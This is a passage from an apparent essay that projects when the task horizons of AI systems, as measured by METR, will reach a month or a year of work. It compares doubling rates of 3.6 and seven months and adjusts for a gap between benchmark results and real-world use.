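The starting point matters less than the growth rate. The 40-hour figure might be unreliable because METR has changed its tasks. If we start instead from 16 hours in March 2026, close to METR's last estimate on the older suite, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches a month of work in about 12 months and a year of work in about 25. If it doubles every seven months, it takes about 24 and 49 months. These dates are all within about four months of those in the first two rows. If the true horizon today is 20 hours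 instead of 40, every path without a stall or jump reaches each milestone exactly one doubling later.

All these dates are for a 50% success rate on well-defined tasks. Naam found a gap of about five doublings between benchmarks and real use. If the same gap applied here and stayed constant, it would push these dates back by 18 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one.
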